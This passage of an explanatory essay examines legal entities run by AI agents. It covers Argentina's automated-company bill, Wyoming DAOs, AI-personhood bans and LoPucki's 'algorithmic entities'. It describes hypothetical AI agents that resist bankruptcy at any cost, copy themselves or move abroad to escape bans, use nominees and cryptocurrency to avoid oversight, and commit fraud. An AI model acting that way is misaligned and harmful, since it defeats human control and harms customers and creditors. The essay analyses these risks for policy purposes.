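Milei argued for the plan in the *Financial Times* on 4 June, with Sturzenegger's help. PYMNTS lists the plan's three parts as leaving AI unregulated, creating the "non-human corporation" and keeping taxes competitive. *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) quotes Milei's argument that if AI systems make independent decisions, limited liability "is a precondition for their existence".

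This argument doesn't show why a new category is necessary, because Argentina's ordinary companies already have limited liability. An owner who can't predict what an AI agent will do does have good reason not to risk her house on it. But businesses already use AI agents and put all their assets at risk when they do, as Air Canada did with its chatbot, and a cautious owner can buy insurance. The draft even seems to allow an Automated Company without limited liability, because Article 14 covers companies of any type, and the "simple company" doesn't give its owners the usual protection.

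The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper. He wrote that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy "would presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate" (quoted by Pearson), because it has no money of its own to lose and no body to imprison. According to the Buenos Aires Times (2026), he fears that non-human executives could ruin companies and dismiss workers unjustly because they cannot be sent to prison.

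A nearly insolvent company illustrates Harari's concern. Suppose it has $60,000 and owes $100,000. Its AI agent can stake the $60,000 on a trade with a 10% chance of returning $500,000. The trade loses $10,000 on average, but without it the company fails anyway. An agent whose goal depends on the company surviving would take the bet, and nine times out of ten the creditors would lose the $60,000 they could have shared.

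Human owners with limited liability have the same temptation, which is one reason countries punish directors who trade recklessly while insolvent. Harari is right that an AI agent can't fear a ban from business or a prison sentence. But he also assumes that it wants to avoid bankruptcy, and if so, it has something to lose, as the A-corp proposal presumes. The draft bill also keeps a human administrator who can be sued for failing to supervise. Harari's objection is stronger against Milei's article than against the bill, though much of it still applies to the bill if the administrator is a nominee who never looks at the accounts.

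Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early company with tradable shares. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built on the site of Jayakarta. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, agreed with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The draft would give agents no legal standing, because the company would hold all the rights.

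Milei replied on social media that a defined legal category would make these businesses easier to regulate because officials would have a named entity to deal with. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *What Happens Once You Give AI Agents Legal Identity*, joined the debate with a letter. In a longer blog post, they agree with Milei's general idea but not with his bill.

### The bill in Congress

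Sturzenegger defended the bill before the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that he said there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

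The committee was due to continue the following week, but the bill stalled. The government's allies revived it on 11 August despite criticism of the minister's proposals (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). About a week later, specialists gave the committee conflicting opinions (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). There seems to be no public report of a vote since then, so the Automated Company probably remains a proposal as of December 2026.

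Some of the opposition is about provincial powers, not AI. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the Senado de Corrientes, the upper house of a northern province, asks the province's national senators to protect the province's constitutional powers. The provinces run the company registers, and the resolution objects to the articles on those registers, including the 24-hour deadline.

A separate bill in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, would amend the existing law instead of replacing it. The bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but it has "human responsibility" in its title and includes rules for identifying a company's real owners. Argentina could therefore still allow some form of automated company if the government's bill fails.

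### Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

DAOs wanted legal recognition mainly to protect their members. People who do business together for profit without forming a company can be legal partners, each liable for all the debts. In 2023 a federal court in California let customers of bZx, a trading service, pursue that argument against people who held tokens in the DAO behind it. The customers had lost money to a hacker.

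Since July 2021, Wyoming has let DAOs register as a special kind of LLC. The founding document must declare that the company is a DAO. The DAO must also give the state a public identifier for the smart contracts it uses, so that anyone can find them on the blockchain. The state's ordinary LLC law applies to anything the DAO law doesn't cover.

The original statute let founders choose between a "member managed" and an "algorithmically managed" company. In the second kind, the smart contract held the power to manage. For example, members might agree that a program would pay $500, without human approval, to anyone whose fix to the group's software passed a set of tests. Founders could choose this kind only if somebody could update the smart contract.

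Wyoming's legislature narrowed the rule in 2022. Management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with their smart contracts, so a program can no longer be the only formal manager. The state also requires at least one member, a person to sign the founding document and a registered agent in Wyoming, but none of them has to make the company's everyday decisions. The company dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no actions for a year, though regular payments made by a program would presumably count as actions.

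The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country whose LLC law follows Delaware's, passed its own DAO Act in 2022. The act makes the same distinction between member-managed and algorithmically managed companies. An algorithmically managed company still needs a local agent. Applicants normally have to identify at least one human representative and anyone who holds a large share of the votes.

In both places, the legal person is the organisation. The LLC owns the money and owes the debts, and the smart contract has much the same role as an operating agreement. Wyoming requires the code to be upgradable, which fits this view, because the members can replace the entire program and still have the same company with the same debts.

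It is doubtful whether an AI agent like Luna could be a Wyoming DAO's "algorithm". The state defines a smart contract as code that carries out the terms of an agreement when specified conditions occur. That definition fits the program that pays for repairs much better than an AI agent that decides for itself which candles to buy. A founder could get round the definition by writing a very simple smart contract that releases money whenever the AI agent requests it. The code would follow an agreed rule, but the agent would make the real decision. This is close to Bayern's idea of an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the software decides, and it leaves the company in the same position, with its human members still able to change the code.

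### Laws that deny AI personhood

Proposals to make AI systems themselves legal persons have had little success. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission did not pursue the idea. Pearson observes that the Parliament was thinking of machines with bodies, which would exclude most of today's AI agents.

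Some American states have pre-emptively passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Pearson names Idaho, Utah and Tennessee, and North Dakota has such a law too. Idaho's 2022 law is a single sentence that denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 law has a longer list that includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. Legislators were evidently thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals as about companies.

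Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. It would also declare them "nonsentient", stop them from marrying or owning property, and make owners and users responsible for harm their systems cause. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 31 December 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends. A Missouri bill called the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act proposed similar rules.

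The table shows how each law or bill would affect an LLC that Ruth formed in Wyoming. She is its legal manager but lets an AI agent make every decision. The table also covers a company formed in a state that allowed software to be the legal manager, as Delaware's AIC would.

| State | Main rule on AI | Ruth's Wyoming LLC | Company with software as its legal manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No personhood for AI | No effect | Probably little effect |
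| North Dakota | "Person" in state law excludes AI | No effect | Company survives, but AI can't fill a role that state law reserves for a person |
| Utah | Government bodies may not grant or recognise AI personhood | No effect | Courts might recognise the company but not the AI's legal status |
| Tennessee | AI cannot be a legal person | No effect | Probably little effect |
| Ohio (bill) | No personhood, property or company office for AI | Little effect while Ruth is the manager | Ohio could treat the AI's appointment as void |

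Ruth's company is safe because it doesn't need any of these states to give the AI agent legal status. Even under the Ohio bill, an AI system could do a manager's work as long as it didn't hold the title. The bill assigns an AI system's property to the people or organisations responsible for it, so the cameras would belong to her LLC.

The Ohio bill could cause a conflict if a company's legal manager was an AI agent. The internal affairs doctrine ordinarily leaves the choice of manager to the law of the state where the company was formed, but Ohio's legislature can override the doctrine, and the bill's ban isn't limited to companies formed in Ohio. An Ohio customer might then argue that nobody with authority had signed her contract. That would be an odd result for a law meant to protect people from unaccountable AI, because she would probably be better off enforcing the contract.

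An LLC with no owner would be harder to fit into any of these rules. Bayern's argument doesn't require the software to be a legal person, so on a literal reading of the law, even Utah could recognise an ownerless company while refusing to recognise the software that directs it. A judge might decide that this defeats the law's purpose, although the legislature didn't state that in the text.

Utah and Tennessee deny that software is a person but also have laws that recognise DAOs, which software helps to govern. Their legislators apparently saw no contradiction between the two. None of the personhood laws regulates how companies make decisions. A state that wanted to prevent AI-run companies would have to do so, for example by requiring a human to approve large payments.

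## Does a legal entity make an AI system more powerful or more dangerous?

Controlling a company makes an AI agent somewhat more powerful, because the agent can act through a legal entity that can lawfully own money and make contracts. The danger depends mainly on whether a human can still overrule the agent.

The most serious warning comes from *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018). The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki uses that term for companies run by software that makes decisions without human participation and that humans can no longer modify. A zero-member LLC would be an algorithmic entity, but Ruth's AI-run camera shop isn't, because she can change the AI agent's instructions.

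LoPucki argues that a company controlled by software could accumulate wealth and deal with ordinary businesses, and that no threat of punishment would restrain it. If one government moved against it, it could copy itself or move elsewhere. Criminals would therefore want to create such companies, and governments wouldn't prevent this because they compete for registration fees. He concludes that algorithmic entities are inevitable and would make AI a much greater threat to humanity.

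### What a company adds

Software can do harm without a company. In one of LoPucki's examples, it encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. But it couldn't then use the money to lease a building, open a bank account or sue somebody. A false human identity might help for a while, but using one is a crime, and somebody could expose it at any time. Business partners also eventually expect to meet the person, whereas a company can lawfully send a different employee to every meeting.

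LoPucki's account explains well why a company would be useful to software, but it makes opening a bank account sound too easy. It assumes that employees could open one, but an American bank would also ask who runs the company.

He was too cautious about the technology. He estimated that a computer able to run a modified copy of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, might cost $500,000 to $1 million. Luna, the AI agent that manages Andon Market, uses a far more capable model and had a budget of $100,000 to open the shop.

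LoPucki was replying to Bayern, who saw few drawbacks in ownerless companies. Bayern reasoned that software with "a single willing collaborator" who is a legal person can already do most of what such a company would allow. They therefore disagree about how much safer it is for that collaborator to be a human who remains in charge.

### Could anything deter it?

LoPucki thinks it matters greatly whether a human controls the company. Someone who controls a company can go to prison for its crimes, and friends or relatives may object long before that. Even an unscrupulous person probably has limits. A company controlled by software with no human in charge risks only the resources it has spent, so he considers it impossible to deter it from its goals.

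He distinguishes those goals from the means of achieving them, which leaves more room for deterrence than his conclusion suggests. If a program's goal is to make money from lenses, the law can deter fraud without changing that goal, by making fraud less profitable than honest trade. The A-corp is supposed to work the same way. Tests of AI agents partly support both sides, because the agents often adapt to known penalties but sometimes look for ways around a restriction.

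Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objects that ordinary corporations already behave much as LoPucki fears, and that governments seem unwilling to punish the people supposedly in charge. The objection is fair for large corporations, where responsibility is easy to spread around. It is weaker for a small company like Ruth's, because prosecutors would know whom to investigate.

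LoPucki also expects software to be ruthless unless somebody programs it to have sympathy. Developers now train most commercial models to refuse some harmful requests, so an AI agent isn't necessarily ruthless. But his argument depends on the worst founder, who could download a model, retrain it to be ruthless and put it in charge of a company.

### Copying itself and moving abroad

A business with human managers is slow to copy, because each new branch needs another person its owner can trust. Software could form a second company and install a copy of itself there. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. If a company had a copy in all ten, on average one copy would survive.

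On average, one of the ten jurisdictions would not adopt the ban, but if their decisions were independent, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten did. The chance would probably be higher in practice, because governments copy one another's laws.

LoPucki also notes that when one person controls several companies, a court has grounds to disregard the separation between them. A court could presumably reason the same way about ten companies running the same software with the same instructions.

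Copying is also harder for many of today's AI agents than he assumed. Luna depends on a commercial model that it can't copy, and the model's developer could cut off every company that used it for fraud. An AI agent running on a downloaded model would avoid that problem, but each new company would still need a human to get an EIN and, usually, a bank account.

Moving the company to another legal system is easier. It can form a new company abroad, transfer its assets to that company and then dissolve, without shipping any cameras. LoPucki accepts that a government can still seize whatever remains within its borders. If Ruth's shop kept $20,000 of cameras in Ohio, an Ohio court could still order their seizure after the shop became a Cayman Islands company. A company that owned only cryptocurrency would have a much better chance of avoiding seizure.

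A company controlled by software would also need a jurisdiction that would accept it. LoPucki examined company law in eight places outside the United States, including Germany, India and the Cayman Islands. None allowed a company without members, and most required a human representative. He thought software could often get around the need for a human representative. In Britain, for example, a company must have one human director, but it could also appoint two companies as directors, which could outvote the human.

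LoPucki went further in Delaware and formed a real company, BA 230 Corporation. Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, but he argues that a corporation can have no directors at all. The company's certificate of incorporation stated that an LLC would manage it instead of a board. The state registered the company and later accepted an annual tax report that named no director. This shows how little the registry checks, but nobody challenged the arrangement, so it is unknown whether a court would uphold it.

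### Would criminals want one?

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where having no body to arrest is most useful. He imagines one that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies. He also lists less sinister reasons to create such entities, such as curiosity or a wish to support a cause after death.

A founder might also want to avoid blame. She could tell the software to maximise its returns, then give up control and let it choose the method. If it committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that she intended the crime, though they might still charge her with recklessness.

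No criminal company without a human controller seems to have been publicly identified since 2018. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because a successful one would stay hidden. But most criminals want to keep both the profits and control of the business, so an AI-run company with a secret human owner would suit them better than one they could never take back. People accused of helping North Korea's remote workers used shell companies in roughly this way, with people giving the orders.

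An ownerless company makes more sense for someone who wants to cause damage and doesn't need the money back. Such people are rarer than fraudsters but harder to deter.

### Do governments compete to allow it?

LoPucki's easiest premise to test is about governments. He expects those that want company fees to offer fewer and fewer rules, because companies can choose where to register. He writes that the race between governments will be "to no meaningful regulation at all". Company fees and taxes supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004 and now supply about a third of the state's revenue.

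He cited an estimate that a bill to make companies disclose their owners had a 1% chance of passing, but Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021. The Treasury has since exempted American companies, which restored much of the anonymity he described. Competition for fees can't be the main reason for the exemption, because the federal government doesn't sell company registrations. The Treasury mostly cited cost, as opponents of the earlier bill had.

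Delaware's draft would put far more conditions on an AIC than on an LLC, and Wyoming has tightened its rule on DAOs managed by software, so the recent state proposals don't look much like a race to remove rules. Outside the United States, Britain has begun to check directors' identities, and Argentina's bill keeps a human administrator.

Delaware's officials do talk about competing, though. State Senator Stephanie Hansen said the sandbox would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. LoPucki feared that the threat of companies leaving would prevent regulation, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez use the same threat to argue for a regulated legal form.

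His premise is more convincing when applied to closing old loopholes. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, a founder who wanted an ownerless company could still ignore the AIC and try Bayern's method. Bayern says legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws to prevent this, but LoPucki replies that one state's amendment would only send founders to another.

LoPucki thinks governments would need to regulate how developers program advanced AI, ban software from controlling companies, make every company disclose its owners, and trace international payments in real time. The laws that deny AI personhood do none of these things.

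### Companies in politics

American companies can spend money on elections, so LoPucki worries that algorithmic entities could pay to defeat the laws meant to control them. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, objects more broadly to giving legal personhood to anything that people can manufacture and copy quickly. She writes that giving humans too much power also breaks justice and democracy.

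People can also form ordinary companies quickly and in large numbers, so human owners can already cause some of this trouble. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, proposes requiring a large majority of a corporation's shareholders to approve any plan for political spending. He was thinking of big corporations with human investors. But if the rule covered every kind of company, one with no owners couldn't spend anything on politics, because nobody could approve the plan.

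### What registration doesn't provide

A company has the right to own a warehouse, but it still needs the money to buy one. Registration also doesn't make the company's software any better at business. Luna had a company behind it and still had not made its shop profitable by August.

A new company also has no reputation, so landlords, insurers and banks can refuse to deal with it, and a bank can freeze an account that looks suspicious. LoPucki recognises a similar obstacle in the stock market, where anyone who controls more than 5% of a public company's shares has to disclose it, and a large shareholder with no human behind it would probably attract an investigation. He concludes that software would have to commit securities fraud to control a public company without revealing itself.

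Registration can also make software easier to stop, since it gives a victim a legal entity to sue. Bayern points out that if an ownerless company did not respond to a lawsuit, it could lose by default, without any hearing on whether the claim was true. He suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance, with authority only to defend the company in court.

A court judgment helps only if someone can enforce it. Strine wants the law to hold humans further up the ownership chain responsible for any company that has no human managers. If a subsidiary's AI agent hurt somebody and the subsidiary couldn't pay, the claim would pass to its parent, and eventually to individual investors if no company above it had enough money. He reasons that "neither AI nor limited liability exist in a state of nature", so society can decide when to grant limited liability.

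His rule would work well for Ruth's company, because the chain ends with Ruth. In an ownerless company, there may be nobody at the top, or only two companies that own each other. A court would need another rule to hold the founder responsible for what she had started. Strine also fears that small tax havens might sell immunity to companies that use AI, as LoPucki would expect, and wants rich countries to cooperate against this. He is somewhat reassured that the companies with the greatest worldwide impact will probably be well known.

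Refusals by banks and landlords probably do more to stop honest businesses than dishonest ones. An ownerless company that rented computing power, sold digital goods and took payment in cryptocurrency might never need a lease or an ordinary bank account.

### Capability and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. Capability is what the system can do. Power is its "ability to modify one's environment", which depends on what people let it reach. They expect capabilities to increase indefinitely, and think the best way to prevent a loss of control is to stop capability from turning into power.

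Forming an LLC for an AI agent doesn't change the agent's capability. An agent that writes advertisements will write the same ones and make the same mistakes. The increase in power comes mostly from what someone connects to the company. An agent with a $5,000 limit on its card can do less damage than one that can empty the company's account, even if both use the same model.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from other fields of engineering to having a human approve every action, because people soon start approving everything without reading it. One method is "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. Another is a circuit breaker, which stops the system automatically when it passes a safety limit. Ruth could let her AI agent buy cameras for up to $500 each, stop it from opening new accounts, and have the bank suspend its card if it spent more than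 $2,000 in a day. She would then only have to look at unusual events.

They expect businesses to adopt such controls mainly because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. That is plausible when the business bears the cost. They acknowledge that companies have often neglected safety when the harm fell on others, and limited liability can create that situation. Regulation would then have to supply the incentive to adopt controls.

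*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool, particularly one that people can control without technical breakthroughs. If an AI agent could get around any limit on its access, restricting its power would achieve little. Even then, a spending limit that the bank enforces is harder to evade than an instruction to the agent, because the agent would have to defeat the bank's systems too.

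Software can also gain power without any legal change. According to *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such a company's owners, directors and chief executive would all be human, so its register entry would look normal, but the AI system might have more influence than it would in a small ownerless LLC.

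### People who front for software

Most formal barriers look weak if a human will sign whatever an AI agent asks. LoPucki describes an established trade in nominee directors, whose contracts typically require them to resign on request. Some give the controller a power of attorney to act in the director's name. LoPucki cites newspaper research that found two people who had each held more than 4,000 directorships. An AI agent wouldn't have to be unusually persuasive to recruit a nominee director, because it could pay the fee.

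A nominee is also a risk to the software. LoPucki notes that the nominee might ignore its instructions, or discover that she is working for software and reveal it. She can shut the software out if she really controls the company, but if she doesn't, any form that names her as the person in control is false.

The risk that a nominee will steal from an AI agent grows with the amount of money she can reach. Suppose the agent pays her $500 a month and keeps $50,000 in an account that she can use. Taking it all would give her more than eight years' fees at once. That would be a crime, but an agent trying to stay hidden might be reluctant to report it. The agent could reduce the risk by keeping less in the account or paying her more, but either would limit its business.

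Nominees weaken formal barriers but don't make them useless, because the law still makes the software depend on somebody who can steal from it, leave, or talk to the police. They are weakest when the nominee is a professional who serves thousands of companies and has no reason to ask about any of them.

### Three cases compared

Suppose an AI agent starts selling lenses that don't exist and takes $100 an hour from customers. In the first column of the table, Ruth uses the agent to trade in her own name. In the second, it runs an LLC that she owns. In the third, it runs an LLC with no owner. The times are rough estimates.

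| | Ruth uses an AI agent | Ruth owns an AI-run company | Ownerless company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could do | Whatever her accounts and passwords allow | Trade, borrow and hire in the company's name, within limits she sets | The same in law, but probably without an ordinary bank account |
| Who could stop it | Ruth, her bank, the model's supplier | The same, and a court acting through Ruth | Suppliers, payment firms, its registered agent, a court |
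| How fast | Minutes once she notices | Minutes once she notices; days or weeks if she doesn't | Days or weeks for a supplier; months or more for a court to close it |
| Main obstacle | The access Ruth gives it | Money and other people's trust | A human whom a bank can identify |

When Ruth trades in her own name, her savings are at risk, so she has good reason to limit the AI agent's access and check on it. If she looks at the orders every evening, the fraud can't last much more than a day, and the customers lose about $2,400.

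If Ruth owns a company that the AI agent runs, she has the same power to switch the agent off but less reason to watch it, because the debts are usually the company's. If she checks only once a month, and the firm that handles the company's card payments suspends the account after two weeks of complaints, the agent will have taken $33,600 by then. With an owner this inattentive, the fraud lasts as long as it would with no owner, but a court can afterwards order her to replace the agent and return whatever money is left.

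Before any fraud, this company's main limits are its lack of money and reputation. Ruth can supply the identity that the IRS and the bank want, but a supplier won't give a month-old LLC much credit unless she guarantees the debt. Her guarantee would give her a reason to check the orders more often.

If the ownerless company had managed to get card payments, it could lose them after the same two weeks, but nobody could then tell the AI agent to stop. The agent could keep selling for cryptocurrency until customers stopped buying or its supplier of computing power cut it off. If it ran on its own computer, a court would have to find the machine to stop it. The court could dissolve the company in the meantime, but that would not switch off the software.
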